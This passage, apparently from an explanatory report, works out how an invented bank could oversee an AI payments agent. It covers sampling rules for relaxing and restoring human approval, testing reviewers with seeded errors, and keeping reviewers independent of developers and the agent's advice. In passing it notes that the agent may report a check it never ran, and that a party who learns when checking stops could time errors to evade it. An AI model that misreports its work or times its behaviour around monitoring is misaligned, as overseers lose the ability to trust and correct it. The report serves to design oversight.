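Lengthening the run from 100 to 125 (100/0.8) restores the original pattern of switching, but it doesn't catch the errors that reviewers overlook. The rule also reduces review soonest for the worst reviewer, because someone who approves everything will complete any run on the first attempt. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends treating long runs of approvals by one reviewer as a reason for a second inspection, and the bank should do the same before it counts a run. It also has to confirm each rejection, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct cases would complete a run of 100 only 13% of the time, even if the agent made no mistakes.

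An agent's errors can also arrive in clusters, for instance when a fee changes and the agent's instructions do not. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the share of errors that get through, but the limit is higher. In the worst case, every case is right during full checking and wrong as soon as sampling starts. The inspector passes 100 good cases and then samples one in ten, so on average nine wrong cases go through before the inspector checks one. That makes 9 wrong cases in 110, or 8.2%, compared with 1.1% under Dodge's assumptions.

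Hryniewicz reports the criticism that only an "evil demon" who knew the inspector's every move could produce this result. That objection is fair for a production line but weaker for a bank, because fraudsters might test the bank with small payments to find out when it has stopped checking. The bank should therefore keep the current stage secret from customers. It should also choose the sampled cases at random, because a fraudster could learn to avoid a fixed pattern such as every tenth payment.

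In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman later proposed several changes to what happens after an inspector finds an error. In one, described by Hryniewicz, the inspector also checks every other item in the group that the wrong item came from. A bank could do this with the refunds that the agent made in the same hour or under the same rule. In another variant, from Dodge and a colleague, the inspector checks the next four items after an error and returns to full checking if any of them is wrong. This catches clusters of errors quickly. If all four are right, the inspector returns to full checking only if another error soon follows, so an isolated mistake causes less disruption.

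Reading all 20,000 of the bank's replies would be worthwhile only if more than 9% were wrong, and checking every refund only if more than 15% were. An agent with error rates that high should not be running. For these actions, the alternative to full checking is to move the affected topic from the agent to staff until the bank has fixed the fault.

A single error should not trigger that, since a reviewer who reads 200 replies a day will catch at least one error on 55% of days. A running total works better, as in a 1962 method that Hryniewicz describes. Each day, the bank adds the number of errors caught to the total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The bank acts when the total reaches a limit.

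An allowance of 1.7 lies between the 0.8 errors a day that reviewers catch when 0.5% of replies are wrong and the 3.2 they catch when 2% are. With that allowance and a limit of 4, if the reviewer catches 1, 0, 3, 3 and 4 errors on five consecutive days, the total goes 0, 0, 1.3, 2.6 and 4.9, and the bank acts on the fifth day. A single day with three errors would not have been enough. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but let a real deterioration continue for longer.

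The count has to start again when the agent changes, because a clean record under the old model or instructions is weak evidence about the new ones. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends more frequent and more intensive monitoring after updates and after significant changes in conditions outside the bank. A supplier can update a model without the bank doing anything, so the bank's contract should require notice of changes.

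### When to relax approval and when to restore it

A run of 100 payment releases with no errors found is far too short for the bank. If 0.5% of releases are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they would complete such a run 67% of the time, even though approval gains the bank £12 per payment.

The right length follows from the costs. Approval costs £4 per payment, including the delay, and saves p × 0.8 × £4,000. It therefore stops being worthwhile when p falls below 0.125%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below this level, the bank needs

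n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00125 × 0.8) = 2,995

approvals in a row without a confirmed error, which takes 15 days. An agent that gets 0.5% of releases wrong has practically no chance of passing this test. One that gets 0.1% wrong, which is just good enough, passes 9% of the time, and one that gets 0.01% wrong passes 79% of the time. The test therefore keeps some good agents under approval for longer than necessary. That costs at most £800 a day, whereas relaxing approval to a random tenth for an agent with a 0.5% error rate would cost £2,160 a day.

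If the reviewers catch one wrong release during the 15 days, the evidence is inconclusive, since a good agent can make one mistake. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with the similar problem of testing changes to an agent. Its procedure keeps the existing arrangement after an inconclusive result but records that result separately from a failure. It allows further sampling only if the plan provided for it or the statistical method accounts for repeated tests.

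A bank that decides in advance to tolerate one error needs about 4,740 approvals. If it instead tries for 2,995 without an error, and extends the test to 4,740 only after finding one, the agent gets two chances to pass. This raises the probability of relaxing approval for an agent right at the 0.125% limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

The bank could use the conditions below. It must meet every condition in the middle column before it relaxes approval, and it must restore approval if any condition in the right-hand column occurs.

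| | Move from full approval to a random hold | Return to full approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors found by reviewers** | None confirmed in 2,995 consecutive approvals | One confirmed wrong release among the held payments |
| **Fraud reports** | None from those payments, after enough time for most victims to complain | More than five from any 20 days of releases |
| **The agent** | Same model, instructions, tools and data sources throughout | A change to any of them |
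| **The reviewers** | Measured detection rate of at least 80% during the run | Detection rate below 80%, or a backlog of unreviewed held payments |
| **The payments** | Fixed limit on amounts stays in force | A new type of fraud that did not occur during the run |

The condition on reviewers is essential because the figure of 2,995 depends only on the £4 cost and the £4,000 loss. Without that condition, a reviewer who approves everything unchecked would also pass the test, even though the bank needs a better reviewer.

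Fraud reports matter because holding a random sample of payments is a slow way to find out that the agent has become worse. If the bank holds 20 of its 200 daily payments and the error rate returns to 0.5%, reviewers will take 12 or 13 days on average to catch a wrong release, and the bank will have lost about £27,000 by then. Over the same period, customers would report almost one fraud a day, though some would report late. The threshold of five reports in 20 days corresponds to an error rate of 0.125%, at which approval begins to pay for itself again.

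The bank can also relax approval in stages, for example by requiring it for half of the payments and then for a tenth. Hryniewicz describes such plans from the 1950s. After an error, some return to the previous stage and others return straight to full checking. Returning straight to full checking is safer for payments that the bank can rarely recover.

A bank that edits the agent's instructions every week would never complete a 15-day run. It could make changes less often, or it could run the old and new versions on the same past cases, without letting either act, and have people examine every case where the two disagree. *CARE* likewise compares versions on a fixed set of cases, because the mix of customers' requests changes from week to week. If the versions disagree on only 40 of 3,000 past payments and the new one is right each time, the bank has some reason to accept a shorter run. It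 still needs a new run on live payments, since past cases can't include a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

Software should restore the requirement for human approval automatically as soon as one of the conditions applies. Relaxing the requirement can wait until a named person has checked the evidence.

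## Testing whether a reviewer is competent

The invented bank's rule for relaxing approval relies on reviewers catching at least 80% of wrong payment releases. So far the bank has only assumed that they do. It can measure how many they catch, but it first has to define a competent reviewer.

### Three meanings of competence

Competence can mean holding the right credentials, knowing the work, or catching errors in practice. Credentials are the easiest to check. A certificate in fraud prevention shows that someone once learned the rules, but it is weak evidence that they will notice a changed account number after reviewing dozens of files that day.

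Some aptitudes may not come from training. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger) describes a test for people applying for jobs screening X-ray images of luggage. Half of its 256 images contain a gun or a knife. The test measures how well applicants cope with crowded bags and with weapons that lie at an odd angle or under other objects. The researchers consider these abilities relatively independent of training. Training probably matters more for payments, where a reviewer applies rules instead of searching an image. But even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

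A payments reviewer also has to know the work and the agent. For example, they should know why a new account number on a builder's invoice is suspicious. They should also know that the agent may treat a customer's confirmation as proof that a payment is safe, or report a check it never ran. A reviewer who knows all this can still miss the error. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed more of the cancers at work than in the laboratory, although they knew as much about cancer in both settings.

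The most direct evidence of a reviewer's competence is the share of known errors they catch at their normal working pace. However, the bank can test only for errors that somebody has thought of, so a good score doesn't show that the reviewer would recognise a new kind of fraud. The score also doesn't explain why a reviewer missed particular errors.

The bank needs to check a reviewer's credentials, knowledge and detection of errors at work, and a high mark on one should not make up for a low mark on another. It can use credentials to decide who may take the tests, and measured detection to decide who may approve payments alone. The knowledge test helps explain a poor detection score. A reviewer who recognises errors in that test but misses them at work may need fewer cases or a better screen, while one who misses them in both needs teaching.

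As a working definition, a reviewer is competent for one type of action if they can explain how it goes wrong and can catch an agreed share of known errors at the working pace without stopping too many correct actions. Someone competent to review payments may be poor at reviewing replies about mortgages.

### What a competent reviewer still needs

Even a skilled reviewer will fail without the authority to reject a release, the time to read the file, or access to the payment history. The bank controls all three, so testers should not blame the reviewer for lacking them.

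CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports a study of airport screeners under a high workload. The share of prohibited items they found began to drop after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. The bank should test reviewers in their normal queue, at the end of a shift as well as the start, because a test on a quiet morning would not show this decline.

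If a reviewer does badly, the bank can give them ten similar cases, each containing an error, with the full file and no time limit. If they catch nine of the errors, the cause is probably the workload or the screen. If they catch four, they probably lack knowledge. When all the reviewers miss the same error, the bank should suspect the screen first.

Incentives can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a larger reward than others. But the frequency of a target affected their performance more than the reward did. A bonus for catching wrong releases is therefore unlikely to cancel the effect of their rarity.

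### The precedent in airport security

The bank can measure how well a reviewer detects errors by slipping seeded errors, cases it knows are wrong, into the reviewer's queue. Airports have used the same idea for decades under the name threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

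The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, they press a button and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. They then examine the bag again without the fake image. If they miss a fake item, the system notifies them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

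The best evidence on how well these scores measure competence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They also used 1,184 of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected images, the odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half.

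However, screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found among the projected images, so a score of 90% on projected images doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real threats. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, so real performance can also be far worse than in the covert tests.

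Some projected threats look fake, which makes them easier to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In almost one image in six, the threat was visibly out of line with its surroundings, such as a bomb at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lay straight. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners would miss these threats 6.5 percentage points more often, but the miss rate across all images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

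A bigger problem is that easy images can produce scores that are little use for telling one screener from another. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin baggage screeners who found nearly all the standard images. After seven months, the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. With harder images of checked luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

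Airports are a better precedent for measuring reviewers than for improving them, because it is less clear that the projected images make screeners better. Scores rose over the four years that Buser's group studied, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. In the laboratory experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known targets raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, who were members of the public, then found more of the ordinary targets but also gave more false alarms.

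Testing programmes need checking too. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the country's airport security agency collect complete results from its projected images, and the agency has since done so. In a later review, GAO found that only one of the agency's two covert testing offices had a new process that produced good results. The other office chose its scenarios largely on professional judgement rather than on the agency's risk assessment.

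### Building a test for payment reviewers

The bank first lists the ways a payment release can be wrong, using its fraud reports, its complaints and the agent's known faults. The example here uses five types: a changed account number, a duplicate payment, a thief using the customer's login, a false statement in the agent's summary, and a payment that a fraudster talked the customer into making.

The bank then writes cases of each type. A past wrong release with the names, dates and amounts changed is a good starting point. Two experts should judge each draft separately, seeing only what a reviewer would see and without knowing the intended answer. If either expert misses the error, or they give different reasons, the bank should rewrite or drop the case. Otherwise a reviewer could lose marks for missing something that was not in the file.

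Each wrong test case needs a matching correct one. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, every checked bag appeared in two images, one with a bomb and one without, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as misses. The bank can likewise write two versions of a builder's invoice, one with a new account number and one with the usual number, and show them to the same reviewer weeks apart. A reviewer who rejects every builder's invoice would catch the wrong version but also stop the correct one.

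The cases also have to look real. In earlier work by Riz à Porta and colleagues, flaws appeared in about 7% of images of packed bags but in 45% of images of loose items in a tray. Similarly, a fake payment is harder to spot in an account with years of rent, wages and groceries than in one opened last week. The bank should also avoid giveaways such as round amounts, unusual case numbers, or seeded errors that always arrive at nine in the morning.

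The seeded errors go into the live queue at random times and appear on the normal screen. Some should enter before the agent does its work. For example, a tester can pose as a customer and send the agent a false invoice, so that the agent prepares the release itself. This resembles a covert test at an airport, and it also shows whether the agent's summary hides the problem. Reviewers should not learn that a case is real until they have decided on it. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no fake image is present.

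If a reviewer approves a seeded error, two separate controls should keep the money from leaving the bank. The payment system blocks the seeded cases using a hidden list, and the payee's account belongs to the bank, so the money would stay there if the list failed. The bank must also suppress any letter or alert to a customer. When a reviewer chooses to hold the payment and call the customer, a colleague can answer as the customer. Afterwards the bank removes the seeded cases from its fraud statistics and from any data it uses to train the agent.

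Suppose four reviewers each handle 50 cases a day, including one seeded error. After 50 working days, together they have seen 200 seeded errors, 40 of each of five types.

| Type of error | Caught, out of 40 | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account number | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Duplicate payment | 37 | 93% | 80% to 97% |
| Thief using the customer's login | 35 | 88% | 74% to 95% |
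| False statement in the agent's summary | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Customer talked into paying by a fraudster | 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| **All types** | **160 of 200** | **80%** | **74% to 85%** |

The overall rate of 80% is an average that treats the five types as equally common, but they aren't equally common at the bank. If payments that customers were talked into making account for 60% of the real wrong releases, and each other type accounts for 10%, the reviewers catch only 65% of all wrong releases. At £40 a day for each percentage point, the 15-point difference costs the bank £600 a day. The bank could address this by training reviewers on that one type, or by requiring somebody to call the customer.

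### How much a score proves

The intervals in the table allow for luck. If a reviewer catches a share p̂ of n seeded errors, a 95% interval for their true detection rate is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula, the Wilson interval, works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" rule. It shows how slowly the evidence builds up at one seeded error a day.

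| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval | Working days for one reviewer | Working days for a team of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 20 | 5 |
| 64 of 80 | 70% to 87% | 80 | 20 |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 200 | 50 |

A reviewer who has caught 16 of 20 errors after a month could be excellent or could normally miss two in five. Pooling the team's results gives a useful figure much sooner, and the bank needs the team's rate to decide whether to relax approval. But a pooled figure can hide a weak reviewer, because three people who catch 90% of errors and one who catches 50% average 80%.

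Comparing individuals takes even more patience. Psychologists measure the reliability of a test as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, rather than from chance. They recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. At Buser's airport, screeners needed 125 projected images on average to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. These figures fit the formula

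reliability = n / (n + 54)

With 20 seeded errors, the reliability would be only 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation in reviewers' monthly scores would be noise if the bank's reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did. The bank can correct for this by moving each score towards the team's average. If a reviewer catches 60% in a month when the team catches 80%, the best estimate of their true rate is 80% − 0.27 × (80% − 60%), or about 75%.

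False stops are quicker to measure because a reviewer can make one on nearly every case. In a month a reviewer sees almost 1,000 correct releases. If they wrongly reject 20 of those, the interval for their false stop rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. An expert has to confirm that the 20 payments were genuine.

Seeding errors probably raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find more errors when errors are more common. With one seeded error in 50 cases, the share of wrong cases in the queue rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, close to the 2.9% at the airport. The increase in detection does no harm if the seeding continues, since the bank benefits from the extra alertness. But if the bank measures a detection rate of 80% for three months and then stops seeding, it would be a mistake to assume the rate is still 80%.

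### Signs of rubber-stamping

Banks will want to supplement the seeded errors with data they already have, such as approval rates, decision times and overrides (cases where a reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposed). Each of these figures can mislead, as three invented reviewers show. Each reviewer sees 1,000 cases in one month, including 20 seeded errors and five real errors.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
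|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94% |
| Median decision time | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Overrides | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| Overrides that an expert confirms | 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Seeded errors caught | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Ana is by far the best of the three reviewers, but only the last two rows show it. The approval rate doesn't distinguish her from Ben. Decision times make Ana look like a rubber-stamper and Ben look thorough, but he may be answering email while a file is open. Overrides make Cara look the most independent, but 50 of her 60 rejections stopped genuine payments.

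A manager can still use the other figures to find out why a score is low. Decision time is more informative when the manager compares easy cases with hard ones. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on a familiar rent payment and six minutes on a new payee is probably reading the files, while one who spends the same time on both may not be. The warning is stronger if the reviewer also approves cases without opening the payment history, or approves a long run of them just before a shift ends. The manager should ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion, because the reviewer may have learned to find the important facts on the first screen.

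### Cases without an agreed answer

Experts can't agree on the right decision for some payments. Suppose a widower wants to send £4,000 to a woman he met online two months ago. He has spoken to her by video and insists that he understands the risk. Three of five experts would release the money. A case like this can't be used as a seeded error, but reviewers see similar ones every week.

The bank can measure how consistently its reviewers treat them. Raw agreement is a poor measure because people who approve nearly everything will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

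κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 100 payments and each rejects ten, but only three of those rejections are for the same payments. They make the same decision on 86 payments. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

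Disagreement doesn't always mean that a reviewer lacks skill. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. This shows that a difference in attitude to risk is enough to produce a low kappa, though it is not evidence of how well people would agree. If the bank's reviewers disagree in this way, the bank should first write down how much risk it accepts.

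An expert can settle individual disagreements between reviewers. The breast screening service in the Australian state of Victoria has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they differ, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This arrangement can't catch an error that both readers missed, and people often miss the same things. A bank that copies it should also send the expert a few cases on which the two reviewers agreed.

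Later events also show whether some decisions were correct. If a customer reports fraud on a payment the reviewer released, the release was wrong in hindsight, but it may still have been reasonable given the facts in the file. An expert who scores the decision should therefore see only what the reviewer saw. The bank will never find out whether many of the payments it stopped were fraudulent, and it should leave unresolved cases out of the detection rate.

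Reviewers' standards can also drift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to put borderline items into it. At a bank, reviewers could similarly reject more harmless payments as the agent improves and harmful ones become rarer. Having the whole team judge the same 30 borderline cases every six months would reveal this shift.

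### Keeping the skill to judge a case

A reviewer who only checks the agent's work may lose the ability to do that work, as Mitchell and Bainbridge argued. When a payment reaches the reviewer for approval, the agent has already found the invoice, chosen which messages to show and named the likely risk. After a year of this, the reviewer may no longer think to look for evidence the agent left out. The problem will be worse with people the bank hires after the agent takes over, because they will never have learned to investigate a payment from the beginning.

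Nobody seems to have measured how quickly payment reviewers lose this skill, so any schedule for practice is partly a guess. The bank could start by giving each reviewer ten cases a week to decide unaided. The reviewer would get the raw records without the agent's summary or recommendation, decide what to do, and only then see what the agent proposed. At ten minutes a case, this would cost £60 a week for each reviewer. New reviewers should handle payments unaided for several weeks before they review any of the agent's releases.

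The bank can also seed errors in the unaided cases and compare its reviewers with and without the agent's help, as Skitka compared students with and without a computer aid. If the bank's reviewers catch 85% of errors without the agent's recommendation and 60% with it, they still have the skill but are deferring to the agent. If they catch 60% both ways, they need practice or teaching. These comparisons need pooled results, because one person will see too few seeded errors in ten cases a week.

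### Objections to testing

Secret testing would be spying, and reviewers may object to seeded errors on that ground. The bank can test openly by telling reviewers that it seeds errors, how often, and what happens after a low score, without telling them which cases are seeded. The screeners in the airport study knew that the projected images measured their performance, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. The bank doesn't need to record reviewers' screens or keystrokes to count catches and misses.

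The objection is stronger when pay depends on the scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. At one seeded error a day, a bank reviewer would need nearly 11 months to see 214 errors, the number that gave the screeners' scores a reliability of 0.8, so a monthly bonus based on such scores would mostly reward luck.

Reviewers may also learn the test instead of the job. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a baggage experiment in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. Reviewers who keep seeing changed account numbers could likewise get better at catching those and nothing else. The bank should spread the seeded errors across all the types, add new frauds as they appear, and retire cases that reviewers have discussed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest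 images when the average score approaches 90%, and a bank could use the same rule.

Writing a test case costs £36 if two experts each spend half an hour on it. Four new cases a day cost £144, and reviewing them adds £12, for a total of £156. Since each percentage point of detection is worth £40 a day, the programme pays for itself if it raises detection by about four points, for example by identifying a weak reviewer or a bad screen. Giving each case to all four reviewers on different days means only one new case is needed each day, which cuts the total to £48, provided that the reviewers don't warn one another.

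### A model standard

The standard below applies to one reviewer and one type of action, here the release of stopped payments. The pass marks are for the invented bank, and another bank would set its own based on what a missed error costs.

| Stage | What the bank does | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Before appointment** | Checks credentials and training, then gives a knowledge test of 20 wrong and 20 correct cases with full files and no time limit | At least 17 wrong cases caught and explained, and at most 2 correct cases rejected |
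| **First month** | Has a second person check every approval, and seeds two errors a day | At least 28 of 40 caught, and at most 3% of correct releases rejected |
| **Normal work** | Seeds one error a day, gives ten unaided cases a week, and repeats the knowledge test every year and after any major change to the agent | More than 12 of 20 caught each month |
| **Warning**, after 12 or fewer | Checks the workload and the screen, has a second person check every approval, and seeds two errors a day for another month | At least 28 of 40 caught |
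| **Suspension**, after fewer than 28 | Stops the reviewer from approving payments alone, and retrains them | Return only after passing the tests for appointment and the first month again |

The mark for normal work is deliberately low because 20 errors are too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If the bank issued a warning whenever someone caught fewer than 16 of them, a reviewer with a true detection rate of 80% would get one in 37% of months. The two-stage rule is much fairer to good reviewers, and the bank still finds the bad ones quickly.

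| True detection rate | Chance of a warning in a month | Chance of then failing the longer test | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 23% | 42% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 87% | 51% |
| 50% | 87% | 99% | 86% |

A reviewer who catches 70% of seeded errors could pass for many months under this rule. The bank may accept that, or it may add a yearly check on each person's last 200 seeded errors, which would distinguish a 70% catch rate from an 80% one fairly well. If a reviewer has been approving payments without opening the files and has no good explanation, the bank should suspend them at once, whatever their score.

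## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

A reviewer can pass every competence test and still approve a wrong payment. The team that built the agent may set the reviewer's bonus, or the reviewer may have to hurry to meet a target. Reviewers may also defer to the agent's recommendation or to a colleague who has already signed. The bank can test for each of these influences separately.

### Independence from the team that built the agent

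Banks usually divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk, here the payments department and the product team that runs the agent. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft applies this structure to AI. First-line staff assess the controls and risks of each use. Second-line staff keep an overview of AI risks across the firm and may independently assess a system's performance. Auditors provide assurance in proportion to the risk. The draft calls it essential that testing, evaluation, risk management and audit stay separate from the development teams. It also advises, on the same principle, that designers should not monitor their own system after launch.

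One reason for this is self-interest. A product manager who promised that the agent would halve the cost of payment reviews will be tempted to call a doubtful release acceptable. Another is that developers can have honest blind spots. If they built the agent to treat a customer's confirmation as proof that a payment is safe, they will probably make the same assumption when they review its work.

The invented bank's payment reviewers can stay in the first line, close to the work, as long as they report to the head of payments rather than the product team. Second-line staff should choose the samples, keep the list of seeded errors and approve any change to the triggers. Auditors can rejudge 100 old approvals a year from the original records.

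Reviewers from outside the product team know less about the product. A reviewer from the risk department may not know that the overdraft charge changed on Monday, and may mark correct replies as wrong. Suppose outsiders catch 70% of errors and report all of them, while the product team catches 80% but plays down one in five of those. The team then reports only 64%, so the outsiders are more useful. The team would be more useful if it reported more than seven eighths of the errors it found. A sensible compromise is for the product team to explain the product and supply the facts, while somebody else decides what counts as an error.

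The bank can test this kind of independence by having the product team and a second-line reviewer separately judge the same 100 flagged replies. An expert who doesn't know who gave which verdict then settles the disagreements. If the expert mostly finds real errors where the product team saw none, the team is too lenient. If the expert mostly sides with the team, the second-line reviewer needs to learn more about the product.

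The bank should also ask when a reviewer's objection last changed anything. In its *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the Financial Stability Board, the consultancy MSP Advisory praises one of the draft's case studies for showing that a large bank postponed a new machine-learning model for its trading business after tests found that it did not consistently beat the existing model. The consultancy complains that most of the other case studies describe only successful adoption.

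### Independence from throughput targets

If a manager tells each payment reviewer to clear 100 cases in 400 minutes of reviewing time, the reviewer has four minutes for each case instead of five. This saves the bank 60p a payment, or £120 a day. Each percentage point of detection is worth £40 a day, so the saving disappears if the detection rate falls by three points.

Reviewers may also rely more on the AI when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their first estimate towards an AI system's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's advice and 1 means adopting it completely. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's 60% scores 0.5. The average was 0.51, and the experts gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure. Giving advice half the weight can be sensible when the adviser is good, but a reviewer who does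 so because they are short of time contributes less of the independent judgement the bank employs them to provide.

The bank can test a target by dropping it on randomly chosen days and comparing the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch with and without it. At four seeded errors a day, 50 working days would give about 100 errors with the target and 100 without it. That is enough to reveal a fall in the catch rate from 82% to 64%, but the bank would need nearly 3,000 errors in each group to detect a fall of three percentage points reliably. It is therefore safer to set the pace by timing careful reviewers, and to make the manager who decides staffing levels responsible for the backlog.

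Rewarding reviewers for overruling the agent would create the opposite problem. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered a question and could revise their answer if an AI system disagreed. They knew the system was right 85% of the time. Those given a reason to worry about how they looked to others followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and did worse. The answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who wants to look independent could likewise hold up many genuine payments.

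### Independence from the agent's own answer

The obvious way to limit the agent's influence is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the agent's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient in 75% of cases. Some saw its suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

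| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three delaying designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than a short wait. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. So a bank should not choose its approval screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

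Professionals show a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could then revise it.

| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
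| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The difference in agreement with the AI is statistically significant, but the four-point gain when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, within two seconds of each other, but individual radiologists' speeds varied so much that a modest delay could have gone unnoticed. The AI's influence was weakest on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists were more careful with those. This is mildly encouraging for payment reviewers, whose decisions also have serious consequences.

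The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those cases, and they found the AI less useful. Deciding first therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to take good advice as well.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found much the same in simulated medical emergencies, where participants decided whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Participants who had already chosen correctly switched in only two of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation then appeared. Those who had chosen wrongly switched in only 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation then appeared. Participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may have been more confident to begin with.

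People rarely change their first judgement, so the bank should not rely on the reviewer to reconsider. If the reviewer's first judgement differs from the agent's, the case should go to a second person.

Only proposed releases reach the payments approval queue, so the reviewer knows what the agent recommends even if the screen hides it. To make the judgement blind, the bank has to mix in some payments that the agent decided to keep on hold. Reviewing these also shows how often the agent wrongly holds a genuine payment.

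Blind review also takes longer if the reviewer has to work from raw records. Reviewing all 200 payments this way, at ten minutes each instead of five, would cost the bank an extra £600 a day, which is as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the detection rate is worth. If blind review raised the detection rate from 80% to 90%, it would justify its extra cost only for payments above £6,000. It is practical for infrequent actions that can wait and where a mistake would be serious, such as closing an account or releasing a very large payment.

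For other payments, a blind subsample is enough. Each day, the bank can pick 20 of the 200 at random and record the reviewer's judgement before and after they see the agent's, at an extra cost of £60. For sampled replies, a reviewer can look up the customer's overdraft charge before opening the agent's letter, which takes little extra time.

The bank can test the agent's influence more directly by using past payments in a practice queue. It shows the same 100 payments to two groups of reviewers, labelled "agent recommends release" for one group and "agent recommends hold" for the other. If the first group releases 97% of the payments and the second releases 72%, the label accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

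### Independence from other reviewers' errors

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how far their misses overlap with the first one's. Let m be the share of wrong actions that each reviewer misses. If their misses are unrelated, both miss an action with probability m². To allow for shared misses, let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses an action and 0 when they catch it, and let Y be the same for the second. The average of X·Y is then the probability that both miss. X and Y each have variance m(1 − m), so their correlation is

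ρ = [P(both miss) − m²] / [m(1 − m)]

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

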